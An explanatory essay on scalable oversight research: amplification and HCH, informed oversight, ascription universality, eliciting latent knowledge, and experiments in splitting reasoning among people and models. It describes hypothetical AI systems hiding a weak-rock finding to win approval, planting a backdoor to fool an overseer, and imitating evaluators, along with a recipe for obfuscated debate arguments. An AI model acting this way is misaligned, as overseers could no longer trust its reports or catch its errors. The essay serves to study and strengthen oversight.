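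Even so, people can understand every entry without understanding what somebody builds from them. A worker can know exactly what "Which of these is larger?" means and have no idea that her answer will help decide whether a dam gets built.

### Goals that none of the workers have

A tree of well-meaning people could also come to pursue a goal of its own, for example through ideas that spread in their messages. Workers pass on some ideas and drop others, so ideas that encourage people to repeat them become more common, whether or not they are true. *Universality and security amplification* warns that such patterns might become powerful processes that choose actions for their consequences and don't cooperate with the user.

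A harmful idea could spread through such a system without an outside attacker. One commenter on HCH compares this danger to an attractor, a state to which a system tends to return after a small disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that made people pass it on would be a poor attractor, because one copying error could stop it from working. An idea that people naturally tend to repair when they receive it garbled would last much longer. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, unwanted behaviour seems to have spread from one AI agent to another in recent incidents, though it is unclear how strongly.

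(Another commenter thought that HCH was more likely to fail through ordinary incompetence, since it is a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running those.)

Searching for solutions can also go wrong. If a problem needs an insight that no worker has, the tree could generate answers at random and check each one. Suppose one in 100 million answers would fool the people checking and one in a trillion is a real solution. A billion answers will then include about ten that fool them and almost certainly no real solution. Christiano replies that the group doing the checking can be much larger than the search, so the search is safe if people can split the checking into small parts and do it securely.

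He gives a similar reply about theories that predict well but whose workings nobody can see. Such a theory might contain a process with its own goals, which makes good predictions only until it gets a chance to do something else. But that process would have to think about how to subvert the system, and if the workers can understand those thoughts piece by piece, they can catch it. Both replies depend on people being able to understand something complicated by dividing up the work, which Yudkowsky doubts.

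One reader interprets him as believing in something like a conservation law, which would make his doubt deeper. By that law, plans that reliably bring about particular, far-reaching results must come from reasoning about those results. If no worker looks beyond her own small question and the tree still produces such plans, the workers must be running a reasoner without knowing it. Christiano hopes the reasoning can be spread across many people in a way that others in the tree can still inspect.

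The workers could also start a harmful process by accident, by dividing the question in a way that looks sensible. Suppose one worker asks, "What does the user want?" and receives an accurate description of a woman who wants her town to be safe from floods. The worker then asks another, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The answer might be to get a dam built by hiding a report on its cost from the town council, or by keeping the woman herself from changing her mind. Everyone has answered honestly, but the second worker was asked for whatever would achieve the woman's goal, whether or not she would agree to it.

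Christiano is fairly hopeful about the problem of messages that spread, because reliability and security amplification can be applied to groups as well as individuals. He says the tools to analyse this are missing, though. He doesn't think being sensible is enough to avoid the mistake about the dam. The person dividing up the question would have to know which kinds of optimisation lead to trouble, and he expects this to go well mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

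## What would the overseers have to know for amplification to be safe?

The theory Christiano hoped for would have to state what overseers need to know about the system they are checking. Suppose an AI system recommends a site for a dam, and some of the numbers in its calculation show that the rock there is weak. It leaves this out of its proposal because its training rewards proposals that people approve. Overseers will reject the proposal if they know about the rock, but otherwise they will approve it, and the training will reward the omission.

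Rerunning the calculation wouldn't help the overseers. Someone in a tree of people would write down the numbers that encode the warning, but would understand them no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese.

### Cleverer than the agent, but less informed

Researchers call this the problem of informed oversight. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent A that takes an action *y* and an overseer B that gives it a reward B(*y*). B wants the reward to match *U*(*y*), the action's real value. This works if A can't predict any error in B's estimate, because A then expects the most reward from the action it thinks is best. But B can be much smarter than A and still make errors that A can predict.

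In Christiano's example, an agent whose job is to write an original story plagiarizes a passage from an obscure book. The overseer may be a far better writer, but unlike the agent, she doesn't know which of millions of books to check. Arithmetic provides a starker example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. An agent that chose the primes knows something about its output that a much more capable overseer can't work out.

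The overseer could look at the agent's thought processes as well as its action. *Informed oversight* points out that she would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Otherwise she could see the thought processes but not interpret them, as with the numbers about the rock.

### What does a computation believe?

In his 2019 essay *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer that wouldn't miss such things. He had no satisfactory definition of knowledge, so he compared beliefs instead.

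He finds out what the overseeing system, A, believes by asking it. If a tree of people answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), then that is A's belief. Asking would not work for a liar, or for someone who speaks only Spanish, but we can choose an overseer for which it works.

The computation under examination, C, may hide what it has found or be unable to put it into words. Christiano therefore allows ways of attributing beliefs that don't depend on what C says. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it thinks black wins a certain line of play, or that it values a pawn at three extra turns. If a program prints 1 for 113,327 and would have printed 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows that 113,327 is prime. We can also limit the attribution to one part of a program, or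 to the times when a bilingual system is answering in Spanish.

These methods can disagree. Someone might interpret the chess program as trying to play like a human, and so attribute beliefs about human players to it. Christiano doesn't choose among the methods, but wants the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would attribute to C. He leaves "reasonable" informal, but his main condition is that the method must not do the hard work itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to conclude that the program knows the theorem, because the person interpreting it would be supplying all the mathematics.

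### Comparing two sets of beliefs

No realistic overseer could meet a requirement that A's beliefs be more accurate than C's on every question, because good information improves beliefs on average but still makes some of them worse. For example, someone who sees dark clouds is right to raise her estimate of the chance of rain, but if the day stays dry, her new estimate is less accurate than her old one.

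Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. Write E1[X] and E2[X] for the two sets' best estimates of some quantity X, and E[X] for the observer's. From her viewpoint, E1 epistemically dominates E2 if

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The bar means "given". The left side is the observer's estimate of X once she has learned Φ. The right side is her estimate, given the same information, of what E1 says about X.

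Let X be 1 if the dam would stand for a century and 0 if it wouldn't. The observer learns that E1 gives a chance of 0.9 and E2 gives 0.2. The right side of the equation is then 0.9, so she must also expect 0.9. If she would average the two and expect 0.55, E1 doesn't dominate E2. If she instead learns only that E2 gives 0.2, and thinks E1 is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.3, both sides are 0.6.

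Φ can contain far more than this, such as E2's opinion of every layer of rock under the dam. She must still follow E1, so she has to believe E1 has already accounted for everything useful in E2.

Christiano limits Φ to facts that are simple to define and that follow from knowing a finite number of beliefs to within some margin. He isn't certain that the formula is right, especially where X depends on the beliefs themselves. For example, X could be 1 if E1's estimate of X is below a half, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.3 would make X 1, and an estimate of 0.7 would make it 0, so E1 has no good estimate.

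The observer's trust also depends on where the beliefs came from. One program might reach 0.9 by analysing a survey of the site, while another might print 0.9 because somebody typed it in. She could reasonably trust one and not the other, although they give the same number.

### An overseer that grows with the system

No fixed overseer can epistemically dominate every computation, because there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore scales the overseer to the computation C that it oversees, and writes this overseer as A[C]. An overseeing system A is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] epistemically dominates all the beliefs that any reasonable method would attribute to C.

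A[C] should be only slightly more powerful than C. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano says the target is for HCH with a budget of *kn* to dominate HCH with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. If *k* is 3, checking a computation of a million steps takes 3 million steps, and checking the checkers takes 9 million. If the overseer needed *n*² steps to check *n*, the same two checks would take a trillion steps and a trillion trillion steps.

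A small increase might be enough because the overseer doesn't have to rediscover what C found. In what Christiano calls the practical case, A[C] uses C as a hint. For example, two debaters might share C's parameters and see its intermediate results throughout its training. They would then get C's discoveries using roughly as much compute as C, and would need extra compute only to interpret them.

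In the idealised case, we assume perfect optimisation, and the size of A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In one of Christiano's candidates, HCH scores every possible piece of advice roughly as long as C's description for how informative it would be, then uses the best one to answer the question. Nobody could carry out that search, but it separates the problem of whether people could use the right considerations if given them from the problem of how to find them.

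### What a trick would require

Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take it over. The overseer puts the chance that the design is safe at 0.9. C's own estimate, inferred from its internal workings, is 0.2. An observer who learned both numbers would trust C's estimate, because C put the backdoor there. This overseer therefore doesn't dominate C. An overseer that dominated C would know about any backdoor that would work. C might instead exploit a weakness in the overseer's reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain kinds of projects. A dominating overseer would know about that plan too, and therefore about the weakness.

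Tricks could still occasionally succeed. C might rely on an assumption that the overseer has good reason to think silly but that turns out to be right. Domination means only that the observer doesn't expect this. Christiano thinks that should be enough, because people worry about AI because of arguments that something will go wrong, and domination would answer them.

Someone who tried a vast number of computations could find one that happens to fool the overseer. Christiano's remedy is to treat the whole search as C and scale the overseer to match it. Training is a search of this kind, so the overseer has to dominate the training process as well as the finished model. A plan produced by the training process might remain in the model only as a fixed reaction to certain inputs, with no trace of the reasoning behind it.

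### Four kinds of reasoning

Christiano tried the idea on four kinds of computation. In three of them, C searches through programs until it finds an *f* that correctly predicts the answers to past questions, then uses *f* on new ones.

The easiest case is deduction, where *f* starts from general rules, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", and draws conclusions from them. People can follow each inference and work out how well the rules explain the record, and so how much to believe them. Suppose they give the rule about Bob a 1% chance of being true, then see ten hands that are each twice as likely if the rule is true as if it is false. The odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance becomes about 91%. Once they accept the rules, they can reach all of *f*'s conclusions themselves.

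In physical modelling, *f* simulates a situation and reads off what happens. People can check the physics against the record in the same way, but they may not recognise what the simulation contains. If *f* simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it, then *f* arguably has detailed beliefs about them, all expressed as positions of atoms. The overseers need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which relates arrangements of atoms to facts about people. They could search for one that explains things they already know about Alice and Bob. He hopes this wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because a simulation that correctly answers questions about people must already encode part of the connection.

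His example of unfamiliar reasoning is a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row, and the column with the same number, stands for a yes-or-no proposition, but the program doesn't specify which one. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is treated as the chance that propositions *i* and *j* are both true, and the entries must follow rules that real chances follow. For instance, if *i* is certain, the chance of *i* and *j* together must equal the chance of *j* alone. Of all the tables that follow the rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from the whole table) and prints the top-left entry as the chance that the market will rise.

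Choosing the table with the largest determinant has some justification. If the rules specify only that one proposition is certain, this table gives every other proposition a probability of one half and treats them all as independent, which is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else. But the overseers may never find this argument, and Christiano expects that many methods that work have no clear argument to support them.

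They can easily learn from experience that the top-left entry is reliable. The other entries also amount to beliefs, perhaps about interest rates or wars, but nobody has tested those. Christiano suggests that people might come to trust them by comparing two explanations of the program's success. One is that choosing a table in this way happens to give good predictions. The other is that, on the right reading of the rows, the world tends to resemble tables with large determinants. This second explanation would account for both the rules the entries obey and the good predictions, so it might be simpler overall. He calls this discussion speculative.

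The remaining case is self-improvement, in which a process *f* designs a new way of reasoning, *g*, and adopts it with little testing. An overseer that dominates *f* knows why *f* expects *g* to work, and can use everything *f* knew to try to understand *g*. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case because *f* had a reason for choosing *g*, and the overseers can learn it.

He worried much more about methods that work without anyone understanding why. Because a search found them, there may be no explanation to learn. Their record of success covers only what people could check, so it can't rule out a process that is waiting for a chance to exploit people's trust.

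### Could a tree of people match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for sudden insights that he couldn't explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story in which he was asked a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and *n*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved all problems of this kind, and said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

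A tree of people could try all 451 street lengths and would find that on a street of 288 houses, the numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) also gives solutions for other streets. Cutting it off at different points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle for a street of *n* houses. Its numerator is 2*n* + 1 and its denominator is twice the house number. For 577/408, *n* is 288 and the house number is 204.

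If HCH is ascription universal, it should dominate an automatic theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* finds no reason to think that step-by-step verbal reasoning could reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions. A reply to the post argues that his thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anything able to imitate today's best could imitate him. That makes him less of a special case, but it doesn't show that people who each work on a small piece of a problem could match any of these mathematicians.

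Another participant guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, and doubted that a fixed multiple of the prover's effort would be enough. He also worried that if amplification in general requires overseers to understand everything a model learns, training the model amounts to writing the program by hand in tiny adjustments, which could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning.

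Christiano answered that overseers may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If proofs have confirmed a thousand of the prover's formulas, overseers can trust the next one. They have to examine the intuition further only when it also implies things they can't test this way. They also need to know what facts a model has learned, but they don't need to understand everything it does. A linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no facts its user doesn't already know.

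The same participant pointed out that "the prover's formulas are true" and "the prover's formulas are true whenever I can check them" fit the record equally well. More successes would support both equally, so a person who began by thinking them equally likely would still think so after a million successes. Christiano questioned whether the two would start out so close in probability, and said that being wrong about the unchecked cases is probably not catastrophic unless the prover is steering towards something. But the overseers then have to find out whether it is, and they can't do that from the record.

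### Whose trust, and trust in what?

The definition relies on an observer, so an overseer can fail it for trivial reasons. For example, an observer who has just thought of a random number will trust herself over any overseer about what it is. One reader therefore proposed a weaker condition, under which nothing else about E1 or E2 should change the observer's mind about X once she has heard E1's estimate of it.

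Christiano replied with an abstract counterexample, which can be illustrated with a dam. Suppose a town has chosen either a northern or a southern site for the dam, and the observer knows which. The engineers don't, but they know that the rock is sound in the north and weak in the south. If she asks them whether the rock at the chosen site is sound, they say the chance is a half. When she hears what they think of each site, she changes her mind, so they fail the weaker condition as well.

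Different observers can also reach different verdicts. A company's engineers, judging by their own beliefs, might establish that an AI system serves its users well, and a user with other beliefs might disagree. This is awkward for security amplification, where workers read only short messages and so lose some of their abilities. A person who still has those abilities can't regard the tree as universal, so we would have to judge it from a less informed viewpoint and then decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. Christiano thinks that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to be safe, we should be fairly happy with it, though it might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He hoped for a better definition that didn't depend on an observer, perhaps one based on when a belief is justified, but he had no way to get one.

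An observer can also trust an overseer for bad reasons. The equation can still hold if persuasive but false arguments sway both of them. The definition describes when we would feel entitled to rely on an overseer, so it protects us only to the extent that our own judgement is sound.

Another commenter objected that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs. A chess program that gives away its queen might be trying to win and judging the position badly, or trying to lose and judging it well. He had argued elsewhere that nobody can in general infer an imperfect agent's preferences from what it does, even by favouring simple explanations, and he thought the same applied to beliefs.

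Christiano answered that he doesn't need to find C's true beliefs, because the overseer has to match C under every reasonable interpretation. Far-fetched interpretations don't make this harder. If we claimed that a pocket calculator has opinions about which sums are beautiful, an observer would have no reason to trust those opinions over the overseer's. C is hard to dominate only where it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate. This partly answers the objection, but "reasonable" has to exclude interpretations that supply knowledge C lacks and include any that would expose a hidden plan. Nobody has defined it precisely enough for a proof.

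Christiano did not claim to have an overseer that meets his definition. His practical candidates were debate between debaters trained alongside C, a version of HCH trained alongside C, and HCH with tools for inspecting C's internal workings. He thought none of them was plausibly universal without extra mechanisms, even if their idealised versions were.

### Asking the system itself

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK). They wanted a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, however training had arranged its internal workings. If this worked, people wouldn't need to retrace the system's reasoning, because the system would translate for them.

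*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator. Asked whether the rock under the dam is sound, the direct translator reports what follows from the system's own numbers, while the human simulator reports what a person with the available evidence would conclude. Where people can find the right answer, the two give the same reply, so rewarding correct replies doesn't favour either.

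Google DeepMind's safety plan has a similar requirement. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define informed oversight as knowing everything an AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judging those outputs correctly. They argue that this would be enough to rule out misalignment, meaning the system knowingly causing harm its developers didn't intend. What a system knows includes habits it learned in training, even if it couldn't describe them, much as people have unconscious biases. Misalignment in this sense doesn't include accidents. If a system designs a destructive compound and nothing in its workings registers that the compound is destructive, even perfectly informed overseers would approve it.

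The plan has a more modest goal, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. They want human feedback on a single output to be as good as a person could give if she understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Their main method is debate between copies of the system. If one copy leaves out information it has about the rock, the other copy has the same information and can win by pointing it out.

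Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons don't fit into an argument. A system may act on a statistical pattern across millions of cases, or on a concept with no short description in any human language. They think amplified oversight should take such reasons into account anyway, but they don't explain how. Debate also has a known problem, discussed in the next section, with arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

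The alternative is to look for the knowledge inside the model. One method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small program called a probe to read the model's internal numbers. The probe is trained to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, without labels showing which statements are true. Researchers hoped it would learn to track truth, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. However, Shah and colleagues report later work showing that arbitrary features can satisfy the same test, and that in practice the probes pick up whatever stands out most in the data. For example, a probe that tracks what a character in a story believes would also pass. Other researchers train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but nobody knows whether those probes still work on questions too hard for people to label.

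### Where the problem stands in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about part of this difficulty. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the system considers most probable. In suitable environments, a capable enough system's honest answers are always correct, so rewarding correct answers seems like a good way to make the system honest.

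Their example shows why it may not be. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Suppose all her labels are right. The model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and either rule would earn a perfect score. The two rules give different answers only on code with a flaw too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method depends only on behaviour, and does not favour any system over others that do equally well in training, it may produce the system that imitates its evaluator. This holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided there is some other situation in which she would.

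The result is worse if the overseer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that is fully capable by the standard of her feedback will then imitate her, because honest answers would sometimes get less reward.

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. It also would not apply to an evaluator who was right in every situation. An ascription universal overseer is meant to come close to this, though only in the observer's estimation. Amplifying oversight during training would not be enough, because the theorem holds even if the feedback in training is perfect. Shah and colleagues treat poor behaviour in new situations as a separate problem, which they plan to address by widening the range of training cases and monitoring the system afterwards.

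Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the difficulty in Christiano's simulated room, where the program represents atoms but the overseers want to know about Alice and Bob. They offer no solution to ELK, and they doubt that it is clear what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

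Other work in 2026 tries to make progress without a guarantee. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators that range from weak to strong, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it after training to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the method depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to that case.

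Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique in which an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto shows a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions outside the models' knowledge, it scored only 0.28 to 0.40. The signal stayed strong when a model was hiding an answer and fell when further training had removed the knowledge, so the method can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

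That would help an overseer who suspects a problem with the rock. But the correct answer has to be among the candidates, so she must already have thought of it. An error rate of 13 to 30% is also too high for decisions about a dam.

To find out whether any such method works, researchers need models that are known to be hiding something. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found existing test models inadequate and trained new ones to withhold security flaws that the models had found in software. They argue that a good test model should withhold an answer only when it thinks the overseer doesn't know it, resist attempts to extract the answer, and keep the ability it is concealing. Their best model resisted much better than earlier ones while keeping the other two properties. Researchers can score a method in such experiments because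 they know what the model is hiding, but they couldn't score it this way on a system that knows more than anyone checking it.

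## What happened when people and language models reasoned in small pieces?

Christiano hoped experiments would show how far people can divide up thinking. In September 2018, Ought began one such experiment, a relay game for programmers. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the first amplification experiments, had suggested it.

### Ten minutes each

The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and somebody new to the problem took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

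In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems between them. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

This result was better than it sounds, because many problems got less time than a single person might have needed. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

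The individual problems are more informative than the total. On one called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and got the answer in three turns. On A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts produced an answer off by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. They made good progress but never finished, probably because of a single line of code. Their program kept a row of true-or-false marks about a number's digits, and that line wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false. The mistake survived until the last player because ten minutes was too short to both understand a program of that size and find the faulty line.

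One player later recalled that some problems came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. Progress was best when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself. For a problem about primes, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also started using square brackets and strikethroughs to show later players what to skip. In at least one document, they suggested that some players spend their turns only tidying the notes.

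The main difficulty in the relay was passing on context. A newcomer could do a self-contained piece in one turn, but some work was hard to divide. To find a bug, a player often had to understand both the problem and the program. The relay was also a chain rather than a tree, so everyone received the same growing set of notes.

### Do people divide problems badly?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the relay confirmed what anyone who has worked in a company knows, that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Goldhaber and Evans describe similar trouble with notes, but the players who solved Prize Strings did build on earlier turns.

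Wentworth's larger argument uses an example from ordinary business, in which a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract together. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them would together. People have faced this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, yet he sees no good general solution. An overseer is in the owner's position, since she knows what people value and the AI system knows the subject.

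An engineer who shares his doubts explained why such divisions fail. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and so develop overlapping knowledge of the whole. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. For example, the best fix for a laser problem may be to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice.

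Wentworth called his essay a rant and said it was deliberately one-sided. Defenders of amplification replied that the copies of one person in a tree, unlike a company's employees, want the same things, so they wouldn't compete for credit or promotion. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who seemed to share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

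One of his readers described a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They stopped only when they agreed that each of them could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection they took. Even honest people who mean well have to find out how much their choices burden everybody else. Vélez et al. (2023) similarly compare people with computers. They think the central challenge of distributed computing is coordinating the linked computers, and that people who share a computation also run into new problems.

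Another reply concerned training. A company has to teach its way of working to every new employee, but every worker in an amplified system is a copy of the same model, so developers could put a great deal of effort into one good set of procedures. Wentworth accepted this and added that if amplification depends on such training, testing it with people should be a high priority. The relay did not test this, because most players worked on only a few problems and had little chance to develop a method.

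Defenders also argued that size could help. If each worker can ask two others, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation has ever tried. Wentworth replied that the problems of real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he would need a reason to expect that trend to reverse.

The time limit may matter more than any of this. Before anyone had played the relay, one researcher who is more hopeful about amplification predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly useless for one of the harder puzzles. He expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long as he would alone, because it is hard to explain a half-finished idea, even to a copy of yourself. He would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Amplification doesn't require the shorter limit, since examples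 of 30 minutes' work would cost only about three times as much to collect. But if harder problems need longer turns, 30 minutes will eventually be too short as well.

He recalls that Ought also deliberately chose hard tasks, hoping to find where the approach was weakest. People divide some work very well, as production lines and competitive markets show. Wentworth answered that overseers would need to divide the large majority of the problems they face, so a long list of problems that people divide badly would be enough to rule out the method. The relay adds only a few problems to such a list, and participants might have solved most of them with more time.

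### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) used a more tree-like structure in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. True or false, the expert built an argument for it out of subclaims and short quotations. A second expert who had also read the review then added quotations meant to undermine each step.

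The judges had not read the review, and none of them saw the whole argument. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, each with about four steps. Of these, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones. When people saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50%, so they had no useful prior opinion. Once they judged the steps, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

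That result overstates how well the method worked, because Ought decided how to combine the judges' estimates, and how high the combined estimate had to be, after seeing which choices worked best. Two other choices gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. A simpler version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, scored 65% with its own best settings, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level of splitting helped.

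The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and they shared a bias that averaging couldn't remove. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim said that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers. Somebody who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, for instance because one of them was a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation was enough to show this. Lost context also made true claims harder to support. A reviewer can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without praising it in any one sentence, so there may be no convincing quotation to show that the review is favourable.

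Judges made other mistakes when they had to combine the pieces. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation can show that something is missing. Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted and found that missing evidence had misled them in eight.

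This is direct evidence that people who see only fragments of an argument can sometimes recognise a bad one. It doesn't show how much the splitting worsened their judgement, because Ought compared these judges with people who saw no argument, not with people who saw all of it. The experts who built the arguments had read the entire review, so the experiment also didn't test whether people who see only small pieces can do the splitting.

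### Summarising a book without reading it

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries and the model summarised those, and so on until one summary was left. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of seven, three rounds would reduce a novel of 100,000 words to about 300. To give the model some context, the program also showed it as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

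People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two the model had written. They had to read only the text the model was summarising, either a passage or a set of summaries. Each judgement would have cost more than fifty times as much if they had needed to read the whole book. People could also trace a doubtful fact in a summary down through the tree to the original page.

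For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. Later models write far better and can read a whole novel at once, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method's failures are still instructive.

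In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Summaries of a mystery may drop a detail that seems trivial until the ending explains it. They can also miss love or resentment that grows through many small remarks, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues found that their summaries often read more like lists of events than accounts of a story. One version of the model, summarizing Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, devoted two of its few sentences to a woman called Laura who had breast cancer.

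Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because each level inherited mistakes from the levels below. The people who trained the model compared each summary only with the text immediately beneath it, so they could approve a faithful summary of summaries that were wrong. Training on the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the whole tree.

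Splitting the task was easy here, because a program could do it without understanding the book. The losses came from missing context and from putting the pieces back together. The experiment shows that people can usefully supervise work they haven't read in full, which is what amplification needs. But somebody could always have settled a dispute by reading the book, a check that isn't available for questions too hard for any person.

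### Flaws that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, the second expert usually knew what was wrong with a false claim, even if no quotation could show it. Debate relies even more on an opponent who knows what is wrong with a claim. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported what happened when people played the debaters and argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string.

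Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who read carefully but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. As the debates went on, they changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive, or from using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it had meant. They could not find a rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are wrong somewhere, although neither can find the faulty step.

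Logic provides a recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a dam is safe. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then the dam is safe". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because in the logician's sense of "if", the second is false when A is true and true when A is false. Bob knows that the dam is unsafe, so he knows that one of the assertions is false, but he can't tell which. Alice can defend each assertion with two more in the same way. After ten rounds she has made 1,024 assertions, and only one of them is false. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

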